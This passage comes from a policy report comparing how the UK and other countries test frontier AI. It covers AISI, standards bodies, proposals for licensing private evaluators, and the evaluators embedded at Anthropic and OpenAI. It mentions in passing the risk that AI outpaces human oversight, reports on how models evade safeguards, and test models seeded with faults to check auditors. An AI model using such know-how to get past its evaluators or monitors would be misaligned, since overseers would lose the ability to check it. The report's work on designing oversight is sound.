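All five can help, but none can make the developer wait. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, which summarises a parliamentary report of September 2026, describes the same gap. Regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release, while AISI has no statutory power and depends on developers to cooperate. AISI therefore sees models early but can't act on what it finds, which leaves any action to regulators that don't see the models until later.

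### Where AISI's findings have gone

AISI's findings reach people who can use them. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. AISI's cyber results also inform the NCSC's advice. In late November 2026, AISI briefed Prime Minister Burnham by letter on the growing risks, and he asked it to publish the letter. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told MPs AISI believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

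None of this has produced a binding requirement, and no British regulation or formal standard appears to rest on an AISI test result so far. In evidence to the UK Parliament, one witness said AISI complements the regulators with a deeper understanding of models. But regulators can use that understanding only if they receive it in time and have a relevant legal power.

A British document can become an international standard quickly when a ministry pushes for it. In January 2025, DSIT published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, developed with the NCSC. By April, ETSI, a European standards organisation, had based a technical specification on it. The code covers how to build and run AI systems securely, so it didn't need AISI's measurements of particular models. AISI's findings would need a similar sponsor, someone whose job is to turn a result into a draft requirement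 and take it to BSI or a regulator.

Developers give AISI early access and confidential information partly because it doesn't enforce anything. If that link were too direct, and every weakness AISI found went straight to a regulator, some developers might show it less. This risk exists as long as access is voluntary, but it applies mostly to details about a particular company. AISI could tell regulators that several unnamed models share a weakness, and how to test for it, without revealing much about any one developer.

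### What an AI bill would change

The government has no timetable for an AI bill. Burnham wants countries to agree on common principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Narayan has been even less keen on a bill. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) quotes a lawyer who thinks this overstates the law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk a civil lawsuit from its owners, but can train lawfully with licences. A copyright claim would also do nothing about a dangerous model trained abroad, where most of them come from.

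The Joint Committee on Human Rights has made the most detailed proposal. Its bill would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses and require prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. A single independent body would monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. This would settle who convenes, who owns the codes and who enforces them. Parliament would still have to decide whether AISI's tests should count as evidence for an approval, and whether AISI must carry them out on request.

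The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. They understand the harms in their own fields, so a medicines regulator will judge a diagnostic app better than a general AI office could. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* notes that the Information Commissioner's Office did not think the privacy problems were "insurmountable under the current legislation". But that argument works best for finished products. A general-purpose model affects all the regulators' fields at once, and it would be wasteful for 13 regulators each to hire people who can test such models. It seems better to leave uses of AI to the specialist regulators and give one body the power to obtain tests of the underlying models.

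Some peers are trying to do part of this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for services such as health, energy and water. According to Mondaq's explainer, Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt wants a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The government has so far rejected a single regulator, but it plans to make organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects that these plans contain no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. Reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who are the victims. A hospital can report an attack, but it usually can't tell which model was responsible or what instructions the model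 had. The developer may have that information in its logs.

The same bill also leaves unsettled whether its new rules should cover government services. Those rules include a requirement that operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, ministers will offer an amendment that commits them to a review of the question. In November a cyberattack, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. It has prompted an urgent investigation into its cause, an expert-led review of lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid review of every department's defences. The three have different purposes but will probably overlap.

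Burnham has also set up an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair. It could settle a dispute between the Cabinet Office and the business department about whether to legislate. Ministers are less well placed to settle a technical disagreement, such as whether a result on a simulated network applies to hospitals. That would need a smaller group of testers and regulators who must give written reasons for their decisions. American transport officials already have to do this when they reject accident investigators' recommendations.

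### Seven other arrangements

Other governments have divided the work differently. The table shows the main bodies as their founding laws and documents set them up, mostly between 2024 and early 2026.

| Country | Who convenes | Who tests advanced AI | National standards body | Who can compel a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cabinet Office and the AI Cabinet committee | AISI, with help from the NCSC on cyber | BSI | Sector regulators, mostly after release |
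| India | AI Governance Group, advised by an expert committee | AI Safety Institute, through partner institutions | Bureau of Indian Standards | Ministries and sector regulators |
| Japan | AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister | AI Safety Institute, inside a government IT agency | Japanese Industrial Standards Committee | Ministries, under existing laws |
| South Korea | Presidential AI committee | AI Safety Institute, inside a state-funded research institute | Korean Agency for Technology and Standards | Ministry of Science and ICT |
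| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Institute at Nanyang Technological University | Enterprise Singapore | Sector regulators |
| France | The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | The four members of INESIA | AFNOR | EU AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems |
| Canada | The federal innovation department | Canadian AI Safety Institute, with two research organisations | Standards Council of Canada | Existing regulators |

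India is the most explicit about who convenes the public bodies. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 make a small group of senior officials responsible for coordination across government. A committee of technology and policy experts advises the group, and the safety institute supplies research and testing. Ministries can therefore bring their disagreements to the group, and the group doesn't need its own laboratory. But the guidelines aren't law, so if a financial regulator and the IT ministry disagreed about a model, the group would have to persuade them.

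Japan's institute has been a hub from the start. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency and works with about ten ministries and agencies. It has relied more on guides than on its own tests. One of its most useful products is a "crosswalk", a document that matches the terms and requirements of Japan's AI guidelines for business with those of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company that already follows the American framework can use it to see what else Japan expects. A hub can do this work well because the work requires cooperation rather than authority. However, a crosswalk can't resolve a real conflict between two requirements.

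South Korea probably has the shortest path from a finding to a rule. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the safety institute a legal basis. The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees the institute, writes the detailed rules and can order companies to correct violations, so the institute could report a new danger to the body able to act on it. But the ministry is also responsible for developing the country's AI industry, the same weakness that affected American nuclear regulation. An official could play down an awkward finding without any other body hearing about it.

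Singapore has concentrated on getting test methods into use. In 2022 its media and technology authority launched AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that companies can use to test their own systems. A foundation with industry members has managed the toolkit since 2023, so it has a clear owner. Singapore's safety institute, which is based at a university, does research alongside this work. AI Verify checks a company's claims about its system but doesn't set ethical standards or a pass mark, so it leaves open the same question as the European accuracy standard.

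France created INESIA in January 2025 as a federation of existing bodies, without setting up a new legal entity. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory, and a government unit that studies digital platforms. This avoids building a new laboratory to repeat their work. But each member has its own managers and priorities, so a task that none of them wants could easily go undone. France also applies the EU's AI Act, so a French finding about a general-purpose model would have to go to the AI Office in Brussels before it could lead to enforcement.

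Canada separates research from standards more sharply. Its institute, which opened in November 2024, works through the National Research Council of Canada and CIFAR, an organisation that funds academic research. The Standards Council of Canada coordinates standards work and accredits the organisations that write Canadian standards. The institute and the Standards Council do not report to each other. This leaves researchers free to follow the science, but it relies on individuals to notice when a research result should change a standard.

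China shows that a standards committee can set a pass mark if the state wants one. Its counterpart to a safety institute is a network of universities and research organisations, while the committee TC260 writes cybersecurity standards. In 2024 TC260 issued security requirements for generative AI services. A provider must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The system must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Providers therefore have clearer targets than most European or British companies. But the unacceptable answers include political content that the government wants to suppress, so a precise standard doesn't necessarily measure safety.

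### Deciding which tasks to share

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, offer a way to decide how closely two bodies should work together. They wrote it for AISI and the EU AI Office, but it is just as useful within a country. There are four levels of engagement:

- **Collaboration** means that staff from both bodies solve a problem together. It suits urgent work that involves few secrets, or that neither body could do alone.
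- **Coordination** means that each body adjusts its own work to fit the other's, for example by agreeing who tests which model.
- **Communication** means sharing information without expecting the other body to change anything.
- **Separation** means working independently, because the information is sensitive, the priorities differ or cooperation would cost more than it is worth.

Thurnherr and colleagues list options at all four levels for most tasks rather than assigning each task to one level. The table below gives a single level for some AI testing tasks.

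| Task | Suggested level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model that anyone can download | Collaboration | There is little to keep secret, and a second team may catch errors |
| Writing common test methods | Collaboration | Results are comparable only if testers use the same conditions |
| Choosing who tests a model before release | Coordination | Access is scarce and time is short |
| Sharing incident reports | Communication, then coordination | Bodies define incidents differently, so they need to compare definitions first |
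| Tests that use secret knowledge of weapons or attacks | Separation | Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely |
| Setting the tolerable level of a local risk | Separation | The people who bear the risk should decide through their own government |

AISI's joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with CAISI fits the first row, since the model's developers had released it openly. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that AISI could lead on new test methods while the AI Office fits them into regulation. This division made sense in March 2025, when AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had evaluated none. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that specialisation is unfair if one side's results are useful only in its own jurisdiction.

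They also see some duplication as useful, and suggest that two bodies could interpret the same results separately when the method is uncertain. The extra work is worthwhile for a test like Zero Energy, where people can reasonably disagree about what "end-to-end" means, but it is harder to justify for routine benchmarks.

The scheme's main weakness is that its conditions can conflict. A test of an unreleased model's hacking skills is urgent, which favours collaboration, but also secret, which favours separation. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend judging each area case by case but give no rule for resolving such conflicts. One solution is for two institutes to agree on the token budget, tools and scoring, then run their own secret tasks and exchange only the conclusions.

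Risk tolerance is also harder to separate by country than it looks. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that Britain might want a different threshold from the EU's for a localised risk. A separate threshold works for an AI system that sorts job applications in Leeds. But if a developer in California releases a model that can attack British hospitals, a stricter British threshold protects nobody in Britain unless the developer respects it. Countries need to at least coordinate their thresholds for harms that cross borders.

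### The international network

Governments have tried to do some of this through a network of AI safety institutes, which they announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and first convened in San Francisco that November. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. France is a member itself and is also represented through the EU. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul declaration but were not founding members, while Kenya was a founding member although it hadn't signed.

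An early article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI Safety Institutes*, set out high hopes for this kind of cooperation. Countries might divide testing by subject or region, and institutes could help determine the thresholds for intolerable risk. It also predicted several of the difficulties. The EU AI Office has a legal right to information from developers, while other institutes have only what companies agree to share, so members may not be free to exchange what they know. Poorer countries may also lack the staff to test the latest models.

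At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made the network easier to keep together, because governments now disagree widely about how much to restrict AI. In September 2026, for example, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

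The narrower focus has produced results. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April 2026 that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had promised that Britain would publish, at the network's July meeting, best practice on evaluating models. The network's guidance on automated tests followed in July. But no international body has taken responsibility for the thresholds that governments promised in Seoul, and a network for measurement can reasonably decline the job. As coordinator, Britain can convene meetings and propose work, but it has no authority to settle disputes between members.

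### Institutes and standards organisations

The members' agreed practices would have to go through an organisation such as ISO to become formal standards, and there are several ideas about how institutes should take part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three possible groups of countries and rates each on its speed of response, perceived legitimacy and expertise.

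| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed the Seoul declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global, like the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

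Fort wants all three to operate at once, with the institutes taking part in each to keep them consistent. The case for using institutes is that they have technical staff, belong to governments and already work with each other. ISO and IEC respond to proposals from their members, usually revise standards every five years and charge for most of them. A five-year cycle would be too slow for a cyber test, which models can outgrow in about a year.

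It is odd that the scheme has the group with the least legitimacy set the thresholds. Fort's reason is that thresholds reflect values and appetite for risk, so countries with similar values are most likely to agree on them. That is true, but legitimacy also matters most when setting thresholds. It would be better for the small group to write the measurement method, which it can do quickly and well, and for elected governments to set the thresholds. Even the small group may no longer be like-minded enough to agree on a threshold, given Trump's view of guardrails.

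Britain's more immediate option is to work through BSI, which is a full member of CEN. British experts can therefore help write the standards that support the EU's AI Act, even though the Act doesn't apply in Britain. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISI and the AI Office pool their efforts in that work. AISI would probably help most by trying out draft standards on real models before the public enquiry. Two teams could follow the same draft independently, and if they got very different scores, the committee would know the text was too vague.

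### Overlapping agreements

Britain and Canada made standards a priority in October 2026, when they renewed their partnership on AI security. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, from 2024, was mostly about research, with staff exchanges and shared computing power. The new text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprints, starts with standards. The two countries will work on "interoperable standards" that let each recognise good security practice in the other, and identify areas for common international standards. They will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and explore coordinated evaluations.

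Recognition could save a lot of work. If Canada accepted a British test result, its institute could spend its time on a different model or risk. But the two institutes would first have to agree on test conditions. If one tested a model with a much lower token limit than the other, neither could safely rely on the other's score. The agreement names neither BSI nor the Standards Council of Canada, so it isn't clear who will write the standards or update them.

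Britain and Germany also plan to cooperate on testing and international standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced that Australia and Canada have agreed to support recognised guidelines on evaluation. Britain and Australia made a pact on AI security in May 2026. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, as a step towards the "Manchester Compact" that Burnham hopes to agree in November 2027.

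Some of this overlap is useful, because two countries can try an idea quickly and bring it to the others if it works. Sensitive information is also safer to share between two governments than among ten. But bilateral agreements are a poor way to write common test methods. Ten members would need 45 agreements to connect every pair, and a small difference in each could leave a developer with dozens of slightly different tests. The simplest remedy would be for the network to own the test methods and for bilateral agreements to refer to them. Those agreements would then add only what two countries need for secret information or staff exchanges.

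The G20 has no standards organisation or laboratory of its own. If G20 leaders endorse AISI's proposals in 2027, somebody will have to turn them into precise requirements, revise them as models improve and deal with countries that interpret them differently. AISI could do the first two jobs, but China and the United States are unlikely to let a British institute judge disputes over interpretation.

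## Qualifying and supervising private evaluators of AI

Governments have too few people who can test frontier models, so several are considering private evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely on companies assessing themselves, or on governments having all the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private evaluator that a public body has licensed or designated. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, says that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants evaluators to compete, and the government to be able to revoke the licences of those that do poor work.

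Using private evaluators would relieve the government of some testing but create other work. Somebody has to decide which evaluators are competent, check their methods, match them with companies, pay them, and settle disputes over access and findings. If no public body takes on one of these jobs, the developer often does it.

### Who has to be evaluated

The American laws and bills differ most on whether a developer has to undergo an evaluation at all.

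| Law or bill | Status | Duty to be evaluated | Who recognises evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yearly for large developers, plus at least every six months for the very largest | Commerce Department, for the six-monthly assessments |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice a year for large frontier developers | CAISI |
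| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted May 2026, starts October 2027 | None | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | None | Attorney General |

From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party each year for what the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as an audit of compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, which includes following its own framework. But the developer writes the thresholds in that framework, so it could pass by setting lax ones.

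The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards. No public body decides who is competent, and there are hardly any accepted standards for auditing frontier AI. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer also redacts the report before publishing it and sending a copy to the state.

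*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a similar yearly audit, but asks more of companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would need a licensed IVO to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate, which is much harder than judging whether they followed them. The IVO would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't withhold or delay it. The company would then have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the IVO another seven to say whether that was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The department could also review redactions that seemed too broad. But the company would still hire its own IVO.

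LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes the criticism in its title and notes that the bill would also stop states from passing new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers.

An earlier draft would have put CAISI's director in charge of licensing, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI, which lost two directors in 2026, would have had to supervise a new industry while doing its own testing. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data.

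California's law recognises evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates that don't depend on the result. Under the law, designation doesn't mean the state endorses any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit would be relevant evidence but not conclusive. CIO Dive reports that a companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

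The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary and flexible in a press release. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source. The final law instead has working groups whose members must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

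Connecticut's pilot gives companies a reason to volunteer. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a company can use its verification as evidence if someone sues over an injury or property damage caused by its model, but not against enforcement by the state. The department may approve up to five IVOs and must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts.

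In Connecticut, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the metrics and target levels, and the department approves or rejects the application. This differs from how Gillian Hadfield, an academic supporter quoted by Fathom, describes the IVO system, with government setting the safety outcomes and licensed experts verifying them. Two IVOs could get approval for different definitions, and a company could go to the laxer one. An elected body should decide how much risk is tolerable, but this process leaves much of that decision to a private evaluator.

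### Four principles

The most detailed design for a whole system comes from Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Two of the four work for Humane Intelligence, the company that helped NIST run its 2024 red-teaming exercise, so they have some stake in the market they describe. They divide the work by four principles:

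1. Findings are evidence, not verdicts. An evaluator reports what it found, and a regulator, court, insurer or buyer decides what to do about it.
2. Those who set rules do not apply them. Legislators decide which uses of AI need an evaluation and standards bodies define the criteria, but neither carries out evaluations.
3. Those who apply rules do not police themselves. A separate body designates evaluators, reviews samples of their work and can remove them.
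4. Those who pay for evaluations do not control them. Companies pay into a compulsory fund, which chooses the evaluator.

None of the laws satisfies all four principles. Connecticut breaks the second by letting an IVO propose the acceptable risk and then verify models against it. Illinois has nobody to provide the supervision that the third requires. The fourth is the least popular with legislators, since Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act all allow a company to hire its own evaluator.

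The first principle is hard to keep if a law requires an IVO to say whether a company's safeguards are adequate, as the FRONTIER Act would, because the answer is already close to a verdict. An official who lacks the expertise to question it will probably follow it. To keep the decision in public hands, the official needs a published threshold and a staff member who can read the IVO's report critically.

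### One evaluation from start to finish

Kalkar and colleagues use the example of an AI tutor that an education company has built on another company's frontier model. Under their design, an evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. Legislators have decided that AI tutors need outside evaluation. (The same underlying model might need none if people only use it to draft emails.) A standards body has published the requirements.
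2. Evaluators qualified in both AI and education bid for the job. Each submits a plan that names the version of the tutor, the pupils affected, the methods and the evidence it needs.
3. A committee of the fund administrator picks one, considering quality before cost. The education company can object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but can't pick a replacement.
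4. The evaluator asks the education company for usage logs and complaints, and the model's developer for technical records. If either refuses, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
5. The evaluator runs the tests and reports what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess. "Insufficient evidence" counts as a valid finding, so that a company can't get a pass by withholding information.
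6. The education company responds and fixes any problems, and the evaluator retests. If they disagree about a finding, a panel of other evaluators reviews it.
7. The fund pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the result.
8. The education company and the body that designates evaluators get the full report. The developer and the schools get the parts relevant to them, and parents can read a public statement. The schools decide whether to use the tutor.

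Most of the institutions in this example don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. Kalkar and colleagues list four kinds: the designation body, the fund administrator, the bodies that would certify individual evaluators, and the institutions that would validate methods. California's agency and Connecticut's department could grow into designation bodies, and NIST could validate methods if Congress funded the work. Somebody would also need to set up the arbitration authority and the review panels.

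This is a lot of procedure for one tutor, and it could be too slow for frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues note that the leading developers release a model about every two months, and a tender, a dispute over access and a round of retesting could easily take longer. The fund could instead assign an evaluator to each developer for a fixed term, perhaps two years, and then assign a different one. Each evaluator would have time to learn how the company works, and the company still wouldn't choose its own evaluator.

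### Paying for it

The case for a pooled fund is that evaluators can lose income by criticizing the developers who pay them. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year, including $2 million from one developer. If a harsh report sends that developer to a competing evaluator, the first evaluator loses 40% of its income. A ban on payments that depend on results, like the ones in California and Illinois, doesn't help, because the evaluator still fears losing next year's contract. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that was refused a top rating by one agency could try another.

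Kalkar and colleagues base their model mainly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies and is funded by compulsory fees on companies and brokers. Drug companies also pay fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but they can't choose their reviewer. Voluntary funds are weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

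The proposed fund would also pay for work that no single company wants to buy, such as repeating another evaluator's tests, training newcomers and developing shared methods. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test.

A fund can't remove every source of bias. Evaluators and developers' staff often know each other and share ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, that this could produce a "monoculture". The fund administrator would also sit inside the designation body, though with separate governance. If the administrator kept hiring a weak evaluator, the designation body would have to criticise part of its own organisation.

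### How much an audit can establish

Two favourable audit reports can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can rely on and conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mostly reaches conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
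| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, takes less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how much confidence an audit gives, not how safe the company is. A company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit after doing well at AAL-1 just because the second auditor saw more. A law that only requires "an independent audit" doesn't specify how much confidence the audit must give. Illinois gives its auditors access to unredacted documents and asks them to assess the company's internal controls, which sounds closer to AAL-2. But it doesn't specify how far they must test the company's claims for themselves.

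Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because harm can come from stolen models and from models the company uses only internally. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a defined system and use, not to a developer or a family of models. They worry that a general seal of approval would hide how differently the same model behaves in a classroom and in a recruitment office. Both concerns are reasonable, but they are about different harms. An audit of the developer can reveal security too weak to stop a theft, which an audit of a tutoring app would miss, but it can't show whether the app teaches fractions properly.

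A related dispute is over which risks scarce evaluators should assess. Most of the laws focus on catastrophic risks at the largest developers, and Kalkar and colleagues think this neglects more common harms. They are right that an employer or a school needs evidence too. But employers and schools can observe many everyday failures and change suppliers, which isn't an option after a catastrophe. If there aren't enough evaluators for both, it makes sense to start with frontier developers.

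### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly worked from a distance and on the developer's terms. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including its raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published text. At the top of the page, METR disclosed both conditions and warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated some of the data.

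A developer can give an evaluator more access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of a risk report by Anthropic, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark the conclusions that rested on non-public evidence. This helps readers, but they still can't check that evidence.

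In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's October update on independent evaluators says six METR staff now have such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

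The companies have good reasons for some of these terms. A report on how a model gets round its safeguards could help attackers, and one on how a company trains its models could help competitors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments validate the company's safety claims, protect against blind spots and make risks more transparent. Embedded evaluators can talk to staff and see models before release, so they may notice problems that a test through an API would miss.

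Kalkar and colleagues warn that embedding evaluators could make evaluation on developers' terms seem normal. They report that tensions over publication began almost immediately, and they find Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. But those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and a bank can't remove them, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining.

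Still, the new terms are clearly better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company has less control when it can only redact a report than when the whole text needs its approval, and embedded evaluators could bring audits closer to AAL-2. The remaining weakness is that the developer chooses the evaluator and can decline to renew. A law could fix this and keep the arrangement by giving a public body the power to appoint the evaluators, see the unredacted reports and rule on disputed redactions.

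### A standards body that sells assessments

BSI, which represents Britain in international standards work, also has a commercial business selling certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Kalkar and colleagues' second principle would rule out this combination, because the organisation that helps set the rules also earns money by applying them. Such an organisation might favour standards that are easy to certify against, and customers might assume that its certificates carry the authority of a national body.

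BSI defends its dual role by saying it keeps writing standards separate from certifying companies. Committees of outside experts, not its own assessors, write the standards, and independent accreditation bodies check its certification work. It doesn't certify a management system if another part of the group has given advice on it. BSI has no shareholders and reinvests its profits. Its assessors also see where companies misunderstand a standard, which could help the committees improve the next edition.

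These safeguards are better than those for most AI evaluators, which no accreditation body oversees. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, so an accreditor can check BSI against it. But BSI also took part in the international work on that standard, so its committees should publish which members earn money from certification.

A bigger problem is that customers may take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a particular model is safe, when it shows only that the company has a suitable process for managing its AI systems. Splitting BSI in two would not correct that misunderstanding.

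### Licensing before the methods are ready

A government has to know that an evaluator's methods work before it can properly license the evaluator. But methods mostly improve when evaluators use them on real systems, and companies have less reason to give unlicensed evaluators access to those systems. So either governments have to license some evaluators before their methods are proven, or companies have to admit some without a license.

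Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensing official would have to find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. On a strict reading, no current evaluator could qualify, because there is no validated way to show this. The largest developers' duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the department had licensed the first one able to take on a client. A strict official could therefore delay the whole scheme, while a lenient one would give a federal licence to evaluators using untested methods. Illinois avoids the delay by not requiring a licence, but its first audits may use whatever methods the auditors prefer.

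Kalkar and colleagues propose designating evaluators in phases. At first, the designation body would check only what it can verify now, such as technical skill, knowledge of the field and documented quality controls. It would approve evaluators for particular kinds of work, so approval to test AI tutors wouldn't extend to testing cyber capabilities. It would require validated methods as they became available. Until then, evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for a question.

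This seems the best answer available, but only if the methods are tested during the first phase. Freedman expects real-world outcomes to hold evaluators accountable, and under the FRONTIER Act an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it hadn't given warning. That works for common harms, but catastrophes are too rare to expose an incompetent evaluator quickly. There would also be little routine work to learn from. If five developers were large enough to need an IVO, two reports a year from each would total only ten a year.

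Public testing bodies could fill part of the gap. Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, sometimes hidden among real cases, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest the same for AI evaluators. AISI or NIST could prepare models with known faults and see how many an evaluator found. Estimating the evaluator's detection rate precisely would take many tests. If it found nine faults out of ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 90 out of 100, the interval would run from about 82% to 95%. The faults would also have to resemble real ones, which is hard to guarantee for dangers nobody has seen yet.

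The legal benefits of a licence should come in phases too. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless it committed wilful misconduct. Some protection is probably necessary. Without it, a single claim could bankrupt a small evaluator, and few would enter the market. But the bill would give the same immunity to an evaluator with a first, provisional plan as to one whose methods have passed years of testing. Evaluators would have a reason to collect evidence for their methods if they started with a short licence and limited immunity, and needed that evidence to renew the licence and gain broader immunity.

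## Private testing in medical devices, building products, cryptography and aircraft

Governments used private testers long before anyone proposed licensing them for AI, and courts and inquiries have examined several cases in which that testing failed in detail. In these four cases, a public body set the requirements, and private organisations or the manufacturer's own staff tested or certified against them. The manufacturer chose and paid the tester in all four. One of these arrangements has worked fairly well, so payment can't fully explain what went wrong in the other three.

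| Case | Who set the requirements | Who tested or inspected | Who gave approval | Who checked the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
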